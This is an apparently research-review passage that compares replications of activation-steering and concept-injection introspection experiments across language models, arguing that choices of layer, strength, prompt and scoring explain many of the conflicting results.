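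The usual alternative is to match layers by relative depth, so that layer 20 of a 30-layer model corresponds to layer 40 of a 60-layer one. This is only a guess, because nothing in training ties a step of the computation to a particular fraction of the layers. Suppose the 30-layer model computes the tone of a text by layer 10. The 60-layer model might also need only 10 layers for this and use the extra ones for something else. Matching by relative depth would then pick layer 20, twice as deep as necessary. The tone might still be readable there, but a steering vector added at that layer could be too late to have much effect.

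### Three methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests how well three published steering methods work outside the few models in the original papers. It uses up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To make a function vector, a researcher finds the attention heads (the parallel units of a layer's attention part) that contribute most to learning the task from the examples, averages each head's output over many prompts and adds up the averages. The researcher then adds the vector to an activation in a prompt without examples. A task vector is simpler, because it is just the whole activation at one layer, taken from a prompt with examples. It replaces the activation in a prompt without them.

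Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods at every layer, on 11 tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads (eight values from 2 to 1,024) and the strength (eight values from 0.5 to 64), which gives up to 2,048 settings per task in a 32-layer model. The table shows the share of model and task combinations in which steering recovered more than half, or more than 90 per cent, of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

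| Method | More than half | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default heads and strength | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after the search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The search more than doubled the share of near-complete successes for function vectors, yet almost half of the combinations still fell short. The figures from the search are probably a little too high, because Da Silva and colleagues picked the best setting on the same word pairs they used to score it, so the failures are more convincing than the successes. Some models didn't respond at any layer, and in the others the best layer varied widely with the model and the task.

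Settings that work in one model can fail in another. In GPT-J, which the original function-vector paper studied closely, a vector built from 2 of the 448 heads did nearly as well as any on the capitals task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect on the same task until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. Someone who copied GPT-J's settings would have concluded that Mistral has no function vector for capitals. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, but found no pattern that explained which models were hard to steer.

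The third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual without adding a vector. It uses the logit lens to compare word probabilities at an early layer with those at the last one, and favours words whose probability rises in between. DoLa had raised one truthfulness score for the first Llama 7B model from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the calculation added up raw scores over the tokens of each answer, which favoured long answers. Shifting all the raw scores upwards, without using DoLa, gave 0.62. With correct scoring, DoLa reached 0.52, and most of the other nine models gained little or nothing. About half of the original gain therefore came from the scoring, but a replicator who trusted the 0.64 would have looked for the cause of the failure in the new models.

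### What Anthropic claimed about emotion vectors

The most thoroughly replicated recent steering result is about emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text. The paper's claims rest on measurements at different places in the model:

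| Measurement | Layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| How the 171 vectors relate to each other | About two thirds of the way through | Each story from its 50th token on |
| Whether emotion readings predict preferences | "Middle layers" | The words that name an activity |
| Whether steering changes preferences | The same middle layers | The same words |

The vectors' arrangement resembled the one psychologists find in people's ratings of emotion words. The first principal component correlated with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal (how energised it is) at 0.66.

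In the preference tests, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then added 35 of the vectors, one at a time, each scaled to half the average length of an activation. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted preference.

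Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights or its number of layers, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment. They can only repeat it in other models, where their best guide for choosing a layer is "about two thirds of the way through".

### The same structure at different depths

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for the valence axis in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write nine stories per emotion, ran both models on both sets of stories, and repeated the analysis at nearly every layer. The highest correlations between the first principal component and valence were 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, both with Gemma's stories. They occurred at very different depths:

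| Relative depth | Apertus-8B (32 layers) | Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.09 (layer 12) | 0.83 (layer 16) |
| 50% | 0.10 (layer 16) | 0.14 (layer 21) |
| About two thirds | 0.57 (layer 21) | 0.10 (layer 28) |
| About three quarters | 0.75 (layer 24) | 0.18 (layer 32) |
| Over 95% | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.18 (layer 40) |

Someone who followed the original paper and tested Gemma only at two thirds of its depth would have found a correlation of 0.10, or 0.02 with Apertus's stories, and might have reported that Gemma has no valence axis. Testing only layer 17 would have led to nearly the same result, because the correlation peaked at 0.83 at layer 16 and fell to 0.14 one layer later. In Apertus, testing only near the middle would miss the effect, which is almost absent there but strong in later layers.

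Gemma might still carry the information at layer 28 even if the result there is null. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors between layers. Every pair of layers in Gemma had a similarity of at least 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the arrangement changed much less than the correlation did. The first principal component captures whatever varies most, so its correlation with valence can fall to zero if another property starts to vary more, even if valence itself hasn't changed. Training a probe for valence on some of the emotions and testing it on the rest would show whether this happened at layer 28.

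Hollowell found something similar in Gemma 2 27B. At layer 26, the second principal component had a correlation with arousal of only 0.41 in absolute value, but the best combination of the second and third components had a correlation of 0.71. Hollowell chose layer 31 for the analysis in advance and found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but didn't count arousal as replicated because its correlation depended on the layer and on the number of emotions in the analysis. The valence correlation varied less with the layer and was nearly the same from layer 27 to layer 34.

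Relative depth can work well within a family of models. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied the two-thirds rule to six Gemma 2 models of three sizes and found a correlation with valence between 0.71 and 0.78 in all of them. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-4-E4B both have 42 layers, but at layer 28 the correlation was 0.78 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 0.10 or less in Gemma-4-E4B. The two studies used different stories and human ratings, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since the axis was easy to find at layer 16 with van der Ben and colleagues' method. So the same layer number can give different results even in models with the same developer and the same number of layers.

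The rule also failed for another measurement in the same six models. Hollowell applied the logit lens to each emotion vector and checked whether the emotion's own word ranked in the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens. The typical word ranked that high at layer 0 in the two smaller sizes, but not until layer 23, halfway through, in the largest. Size may not explain the difference, because Google trained the smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the largest from scratch.

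The similar peak correlations also make the two open models look more like Claude than the evidence supports. The open models' correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 are the highest from many layers and two sets of stories, while Claude's 0.81 comes from one layer and a different set of human ratings. Claude's figure is also imprecise because only 45 of the emotions had ratings. With the same 45 emotions, Hollowell's correlation of 0.72 had a 95 per cent interval from 0.54 to 0.85. The correlation for arousal depended heavily on the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's but never exceeding 0.21 in either model with Apertus's. Neither van der Ben and colleagues nor Hollowell tested steering, so their results concern only how the models represent emotions.

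### A null result from a different baseline

Jeong (2026) reports a more negative result in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*. Anthropic's subtraction method failed to produce a space organised by valence in small models, according to Jeong, because no pair of opposite emotions had vectors pointing in opposite directions. In SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, the vectors for "happy" and "sad" had a cosine similarity of +0.32.

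Jeong, however, subtracted the average activation for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for happy stories, (3, −1) for sad ones and (0, 0) for neutral text. The first number is high for any emotional story, and the second tracks valence. Subtracting the neutral average leaves (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of +0.8. Subtracting the average of the two emotions leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine similarity of −1. So Jeong's positive similarities are compatible with a clear valence axis.

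Jeong also took the vectors from the middle layer of every model, based on a test of four layers in SmolLM2. The emotion vectors there were most distinct at 50 per cent depth, where their average similarity was 0.36, but they were almost as distinct at 75 per cent, where it was 0.41. This test rules out very early and very late layers in SmolLM2 but gives little evidence about the best layer in the other models. A later study, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), found that the extraction method, smaller settings within it and even the numerical precision of the calculations all affect how well two sets of emotion vectors agree.

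### A strong correlation with the wrong sign

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, did test steering, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Hong generated 205,200 new stories, as many as in the original, and took the vectors from layer 21 of 32. The original paper left out several details of the preference experiment, so Hong had to choose:

- how quickly the Elo ratings change after each comparison
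- which half of the activities receives the vector (every other one in each category)
- which "middle layers" to steer (only layer 21)
- exactly which tokens count as the activity (an approximate match by character position)

The readings replicated well. The "content" vector predicted preference with a correlation of 0.70, close to the 0.71 for "blissful" in Claude, and the correlation for "hostile" was −0.71. One check nearly produced a false null because of how Hong counted tokens. Hong wanted at least 20 of the 171 vectors to have their own emotion word among the top 20 logit-lens tokens, and at first only 9 did. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and Hong had counted only the version without. Counting both raised the number to 57.

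The steering results were very different from Claude's:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating, pleasant emotion | +212 ("blissful") | −4.6 ("content") |
| Change in rating, "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between readings and steering effects | 0.85 | −0.96 |

Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved ratings in the expected direction. Each vector is a difference in means, so its sign is not arbitrary as a principal component's is, and the readings had the expected sign. An arbitrary sign therefore can't explain the result.

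Hong's explanation is that pleasant emotions raised Llama's ratings of helpful and engaging activities but lowered its ratings of unpleasant and unsafe ones by more. Of the 32 activities in the steered group, 12 were unpleasant or unsafe. If those 12 lost 18 points each and the other 20 gained 4 each, the average change would be −4.25. In an earlier run with only four of the eight categories, "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points, but in the full run it lowered the average by 4.5. This makes the explanation plausible, but Hong doesn't give the figures for each category that would test it directly. Claude's average was positive with all eight categories, and *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong's blog post about the work, attributes the difference to Llama's safety training. Steering one layer instead of several could also explain it.

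The difference in effect size between the models is harder to explain. Hong puts it at a factor of about 50, although for "hostile" it is more than 400. Hong argues that Llama has weaker preferences, so its ratings cover a narrower range (690 points against about 2,500), but that would account for a factor of less than four. The two ranges also measure different things, since Llama's is based on category averages and Claude's on individual activities. In Hong's plots, Llama's ratings of individual activities run from about 400 to 1,600, which reduces the factor to about two.

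Weak preferences should make a model easier to steer. Hong uses an S-shaped curve to convert the gap between the two options' scores into a probability, and the curve is steepest where the gap is zero. Widening the gap from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the probability by 4.8 percentage points, while widening it from 2.0 to 2.2 raises it by only 1.9. The vectors probably changed the scores themselves very little. Hong acknowledges that steering a single layer could have affected the size of the result.

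A correlation doesn't depend on how large the effects are, and emotion vectors differ from each other largely along the valence axis. If moving along that axis has any consistent effect on the average rating, pleasant and unpleasant emotions will fall at opposite ends of a line and the correlation will be close to 1 or −1. Hong nevertheless treats the correlation of −0.96 as evidence of a robust causal structure, and the replication would have passed with any correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative. Hong also steered with the 35 emotions that predicted preference most strongly, which left out the ones in the middle that might have weakened the correlation. There was no random-direction control to show whether a change of 4.6 points is unusual.

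Whether this counts as a replication depends on the claim. Hong replicated the finding that emotion readings predict preferences. Hong's test in Llama at this setting did not replicate the claim that pleasant emotions make activities more attractive and hostile ones make them less so, because that claim specifies the direction of the effect. There is modest support for the looser claim that these vectors affect preferences in some way. This doesn't show that Claude's result was wrong. Steering several middle layers and reporting each category separately would be a fairer test of whether Llama behaves differently.

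### The same architecture with different training

Two models with the same architecture have the same number of layers, so their layers are easy to match, but training can still change the result. Ordinary chat training seems to have little effect on some readings. In Hollowell's Gemma 2 models, it raised the correlation with valence slightly at each size, from about 0.72 to 0.77. Training a model to reason at length before it answers may matter more, at least for steering.

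*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, ICML 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same design that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger model R1. The test questions often lead people into well-known errors, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. Liu and Sreedhar used a linear probe on activations from before the answer to find a direction for bias toward these errors, then added it continuously.

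In the instruction-tuned model, the share of tempting wrong answers fell steadily from 69 per cent at a steering strength of −5 to 31 per cent at +5, and none of the outputs were incoherent. In the reasoning model, Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where the probe was most accurate. The share of wrong answers changed little and did not rise or fall consistently with steering strength. At layer 31, for example, it varied by only 5 percentage points over the full range. A probe could still detect the bias in the reasoning model's activations, so someone who tested only the probe would have reported a successful replication.

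Such comparisons also need the unsteered behaviour of both models, because reasoning training can change it greatly. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the rate of tempting errors was 19.6 per cent for the instruction-tuned version and 0.4 per cent for the reasoning version, which leaves almost no errors for a bias-reducing vector to remove. Reasoning training can also have the opposite effect. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the probability of choosing a prejudiced "criminal" label was 0.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 58.6 per cent for its reasoning-trained version. A vector that multiplies the odds of an answer by four raises its probability from 50 to 80 per cent, but only from 1 to about 4 per cent, so the same change in odds can look like a large effect in one model and a negligible effect in the other.

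A low starting rate doesn't explain Liu and Sreedhar's main result, because the reasoning model still made many of these errors on two of the three kinds of question they steered. The steering strength might explain it, because they used the same scale in both models, and that may be too weak for a model that has larger activations or whose answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that this fixed kind of steering can fail where the bias remains readable. They leave open whether a recalibrated vector, or one added at more layers, would work.

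## The disputed replication of concept injection

In 2025 Anthropic published evidence that some Claude models could occasionally detect when a researcher was adding a steering vector to their activations, and could name the concept it represented. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on more than a dozen open models. Some found no effect, some found part of it, and two attempts on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave very different results.

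### Asking Claude about an injected thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes concept injection, which is ordinary steering except that the model has to report on the steering. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded the activation at the last token before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words.

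In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector at the layer it came from, starting at the line break before this question and continuing to the end of the answer, and tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

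Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different report.
- **Internality:** this influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier words.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally registers that it has the thought, instead of just turning the thought into words.

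Another Claude model judged each answer. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept, and the claim had to come before any mention of the concept. An answer that started talking about bread and then identified bread as the injected thought would fail, because the tested model could have worked out the concept from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with 50 random words at the best layer and strength. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, none of the production models falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Each setting had only 50 injection trials, so the 95 per cent interval would run from about 11 to 33 per cent even if the setting had been fixed in advance. Choosing the best setting also biases the success rate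 upwards, although a reworded prompt gave a similar 18 per cent.

Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment doesn't directly demonstrate the fourth criterion, but argues for it indirectly. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model answer "yes" when asked about an injection. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and they didn't produce more "yes" answers. Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors. Even at a length matching strength 8, they succeeded by this measure on only 9 of 100 trials.

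### No successes in 400 trials

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026), a blog post by an independent researcher, tested whether large chat models in general can detect injected concepts. The researcher injected concepts at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through, and had a Claude model check each response for a claim of detection, the right concept, the right order and a coherent answer. None of the 400 injection trials met all four conditions, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection.

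The 400 trials break down as follows:

2 concepts × 5 strengths × 2 prompts × 20 repeats = 400

The concepts were "love" and "all caps", and the strengths were 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. Only 80 trials therefore share a strength, and only 40 share both a strength and a prompt.

Steering often works only within a narrow range of strengths, so some of the 400 trials may have had no chance of success. If every trial had the same chance, no successes in 400 would rule out a rate above 0.75 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the effect can appear at only one of the five strengths, 80 trials are relevant and the limit is 3.7 per cent. If it also requires one particular prompt, 40 trials are relevant and the limit is 7.2 per cent. All three limits are well below 20 per cent, so Llama clearly didn't match Claude's reported rate with these concepts at these settings. But the experiment could easily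 have missed a small effect. If the true rate were 3 per cent at a single strength, 80 trials would produce no successes about 9 per cent of the time, and 40 trials about 30 per cent of the time.

The answers also suggest that several strengths were unsuitable. For "all caps", at strengths below about 11, the model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept. Above that, it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. Three of the five strengths were above that point, and for "love" the change came at an even lower strength. The author then tested finer steps around this point and various strengths at layers 70, 90 and 100, again without success. The post doesn't give the number of trials in these checks.

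The author lists several reasons why the null result might be wrong, including that it covers only two concepts. Neither is among the 50 words behind Lindsey's 20 per cent figure, so that figure isn't a precise benchmark for them. "All caps" comes from Lindsey's opening examples, which Lindsey describes as cherry-picked.

Some concepts are much easier for a model to detect than others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and divided them into an easy group of 242 and a hard group of 258. On average, the model detected the easy concepts 66.1 per cent of the time and the hard ones 8.8 per cent of the time. If Llama had a similar split, two randomly chosen concepts would both be hard about 27 per cent of the time. Testing the same two concepts 200 times each does not reduce this risk.

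The author also had to compress the model's weights to 8 bits per number to afford to run it, and used different injection code from Anthropic's. Neither seems to have stopped the vectors from affecting the output, since strong injections filled the text with the concept. But these differences could have made the model incoherent at lower strengths than usual. The documentation for the injection software, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, shows separate options for the vector's scale and for matching its norm, or length. The post lists its strengths as plain numbers, with no indication of whether norm matching was on, so these strengths can't be compared directly with Lindsey's 1 to 8.

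### The same model at layer 30

The choice of layer is a more important problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran nearly the same test on the same model with 821 concepts. They tried layers 20 to 90 in steps of ten and based their main results on four injection strengths, which gave 3,284 injection trials per layer. Llama reported an injection in 31.7 per cent of its coherent answers at layer 30, but only 4.3 per cent at layer 70. It named the right concept 12.9 per cent of the time at layer 30 and 0.7 per cent at layer 80. It gave no false alarms in 50 trials without an injection.

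The blog post tested layers 70, 84, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald also found little effect in this part of the model, as far as their tests overlap. At a success rate of 0.7 per cent, 80 trials would produce no successes 57 per cent of the time. The two experiments therefore mostly agree about the later layers, and the apparent contradiction comes largely from their different settings. Testing two thirds of the way through the model was reasonable, because injection at that depth had worked in Claude and in the blog post's pilot runs on smaller models, but in Llama 405B the effect was strongest about a quarter of the way through.

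The best-known results come from very different depths, and they also measure different things:

| Experiment | Model | Layers that received the vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About two thirds of the way through | About 20% detected and named |
| Blog post | Llama 3.1 405B | 84 of 126 | 0 of 400 detected and named |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 of 126 | 12.9% of coherent answers detected and named |
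| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 37 of 62 | 4.6% detected and named at strength 2 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 21 to 42 of 64 | 39.9% probability of "yes" with the best document |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 32 | 88% accuracy at finding the altered sentence |

Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 because it gave the highest rate of detecting and naming concepts in Gemma. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that Llama 3.1 8B could locate an injection only if it was in the first few layers. Both Llama models did best with early injections, which might be a pattern in the Llama family, but the tasks were too different to establish it.

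The best layer can also change with the question, even within one model. In another experiment, Lindsey prefilled Claude's reply with an unrelated word, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. Injecting the word's vector into the activations before the reply made Claude more likely to call it intentional, but only at layers slightly past the middle. Injecting it at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect.

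The same injection strength also has a different effect at another layer. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tests concept injection in models that also accept images as input, reports that concept vectors become about 20 times longer between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma 3 27B. A replicator who changes the layer should therefore search for the strength again.

### Whether Anthropic's training explains the difference

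The blog post tentatively attributes Claude's success to Anthropic's post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, combined with the scale of Anthropic's largest models. This inference depends on Llama lacking the ability. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that Llama has at least some of it and that the post's experiments tested the wrong layers.

Even a complete null result in Llama would have been weak evidence about Anthropic's training, because Claude and Llama also differ in pretraining data, architecture, and possibly size, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. The other Claude models Lindsey tested also had Anthropic's post-training, yet most did worse than Opus 4 and 4.1, and their results didn't closely follow their general capability.

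Post-training seems to matter, but it doesn't have to be Anthropic's. Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B saved after each stage of its training. The base model and the version trained to imitate example answers both often claimed to detect an injected thought, whether or not there was one. False alarms fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the model still detected some injections. When Macar and colleagues repeated this stage themselves, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points, but the gap almost disappeared when they shuffled which answer was preferred.

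This shows that a common training method, used by a different developer, can be enough to produce some detection. But OLMo's rate of both detecting and naming the concept was low, at 3.5 per cent in the official version after this stage and 7 per cent in the repeated training. So something about Anthropic's training or models could still explain why Claude did better.

The post suggests one such explanation. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found "evidence carrier" features that respond to an injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "no". Anthropic's training might have weakened the gates in Claude, which would let the signal reach the answer. The post describes this evidence as coming from Anthropic's models, but Macar and colleagues worked with open models. Their results therefore don't show whether Claude has such gates or, if it does, whether they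 are weak.

A trained habit of denial can hide detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They saw similar results in four other models. Removing the refusal direction would also be a useful test in Llama 405B, because if the null result disappeared, it couldn't have meant that the model lacks the information.

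### When the answer is "no" but the middle layers favour "yes"

Some replications disagree because they score different things. The blog post required four conditions to be met at once, so a low score doesn't show which condition failed. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports detection separately from its combined score for this reason. At high injection strengths, Llama 405B often named the concept but failed on coherence, which is different from not registering the vector at all.

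How a paper treats incoherent answers can also change its percentage a lot. Lindsey counted them as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald left them out. If 80 of 100 answers are nonsense and 6 of the other 20 report an injection, the first method gives 6 per cent and the second gives 30. Lederman and Mahowald included injection strengths at which as few as 5 per cent of answers were coherent at some layers. They also told their judge to be very lenient about the concept, so that "weather" would count as correct for "lightning". Their 12.9 per cent therefore isn't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20 per cent.

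In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added vectors to Qwen2.5 Coder 32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then switched off the steering and asked the model whether a vector had been injected. The vector was no longer acting directly on the answer, but some trace of it could remain in the information the model stores about earlier tokens.

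With a basic prompt, the model almost always favoured "no". The average probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. Adding the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information from earlier internal states can reach later tokens raised these figures to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this question.

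The logit lens showed a strong signal inside the model. The vectors entered at layers 21 to 42, and a difference between injected and normal trials appeared around layer 48. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent after an injection, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The final answer therefore leaves out something present a few layers earlier, though the logit lens can't show whether the model recognises this as information about itself. Lederman and Mahowald saw similar late suppression in Llama 405B and Qwen3 235B, even on trials where the model denied the injection.

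Sampling a few answers from Qwen with the basic prompt would have produced a null result, while using the longer prompt or examining the middle layers would have shown a large effect. Neither result would be a mistake, but only the second would be evidence about whether the information was present.

The same prompt can also help one model and hurt another. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged accuracy with and without an injection, so chance is 50 per cent. The explanatory document raised this average in Qwen 32B but lowered it from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B. In Qwen 32B, asking whether a concept seemed particularly salient, without mentioning how the injection worked, was more effective than describing the injection accurately. But that question is easier to answer without introspection, because the vector is designed to make its concept more salient.

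Prompting may also explain a disagreement about Qwen2.5 72B. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that the model almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that it detected injections with only 55 per cent accuracy under the basic prompt, but with 79 to 94 per cent accuracy when they added any of their documents.

### A general push towards "yes"

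The sceptical explanation is that an injection disturbs the model and makes it more likely to answer "yes" to many questions, including the one about injected thoughts. If the steering continues during the answer, the vector then makes the model likely to mention the injected concept. A model could pass Lindsey's test this way without detecting the injection.

*Introspection or entropy?* (2026) makes this case with 14 open models from five families. It tests 50 concepts at seven depths, from 14 to 100 per cent of the way through each model, and at five strengths from 3.5 to 6. It uses the same vectors in trials with the injection question and in trials with factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat.

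The author argues that researchers should compare logits, the scores a model computes before it turns them into probabilities, instead of counting answers. Suppose the score for "yes" is 2 points below the score for "no" on the injection question and 10 points below it on the question about the Earth. If an injection raises the score for "yes" by 4 points on both, the probability of "yes" goes from 12 to 88 per cent on the first question but only from 0.005 to 0.25 per cent on the second. Counting answers would show an effect only on the injection question. This is a fair criticism of Lindsey's control, which relied on the rate of "yes" answers.

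On average across the 14 models, the injection question shifted no more than the factual ones (a difference of 0.013 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.16). But this average combines large effects in opposite directions, from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in Qwen 32B, so it is poor evidence that the two kinds of question shift equally in any particular model.

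More specifically, the author proposes that injections push the difference between the two scores towards zero, making a confident "no" or a confident "yes" less confident. To test this, the author asked questions whose normal answer was "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. Several models moved towards "no", as predicted, but others didn't. The pattern was clearer when the author compared individual questions, since those with the largest initial differences tended to shift most.

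Hahami and colleagues found a much closer match between the shifts on detection and factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 0 and strength 5, an injection raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 points on the detection question and 3.22 points on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Correcting for the model's usual preference for "no" would have given 97.3 per cent detection accuracy at this setting, but the factual questions showed that this was an artefact. Without the correction, the model would on average still have favoured "no" after the injection, because its usual preference for "no" was 3.96 points.

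The sceptical explanation fits less well in the largest open models. Using the logit lens, Lederman and Mahowald found that injections raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" on the injection question, but mostly left it unchanged or lowered it on ordinary factual questions. Less ordinary questions did produce false claims. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen3 235B said 29 per cent of the time that it could feel hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than it made either false claim, so a bias towards "yes" probably explains only part of the effect.

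Macar and colleagues tested the simpler idea that some vectors happen to point in a "yes" direction. If so, a vector and its opposite shouldn't both make Gemma report an injection. For each of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, they steered with the difference between the two concepts' vectors, in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both directions led to detection. This is evidence against a single "yes" direction, but it is consistent with the theory that injections make the model less certain, which predicts that opposite disturbances can have the same effect.

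Random vectors are a better test of the general disturbance theory. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected random noise of the same length instead of the concept vectors, it hardly changed the probability of "yes". If general disturbance explains the effect, concept vectors must disturb the model more than random ones do, perhaps because random directions have little effect on later layers.

*Introspection or entropy?* left the steering on while the model answered, according to a reply from an author of *Latent Introspection*. This adds noise to the answer and makes it impossible to tell whether the model names a concept because it detected the concept or because the vector is still promoting the word. Switching off the steering before the question removes this problem, but the model could still be reacting to something unusual without recognising it as a change to its own activations.

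### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Detecting an injection and identifying its content may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3 235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama 405B's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Partial access to the content would probably have produced guesses related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

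Lederman and Mahowald also tested Qwen with steering that stopped at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that continued steering pushes some guesses towards the right word.

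This also affects how to interpret another test in *Introspection or entropy?*. Its author injected one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked whether the model detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept. The author takes this as evidence against introspection, but we would also expect this result from a model that can detect an injection without knowing its content. Lederman and Mahowald count such detection as a form of introspection, so the two sides disagree here more about what counts as introspection than about the data.

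Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results with Qwen 32B are harder to fit into this account. The researchers switched off the steering and asked the model to choose the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, then read its choice near the end of the network. With the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Information about the concept clearly survived after the steering was switched off. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of steering can persist without the model recognising them as a thought, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't settle this.

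Singh and colleagues question whether even the detection reports are about the model's internal state. In Lindsey's experiment, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model that reacted to anything strange would have scored just as well. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, the models still couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

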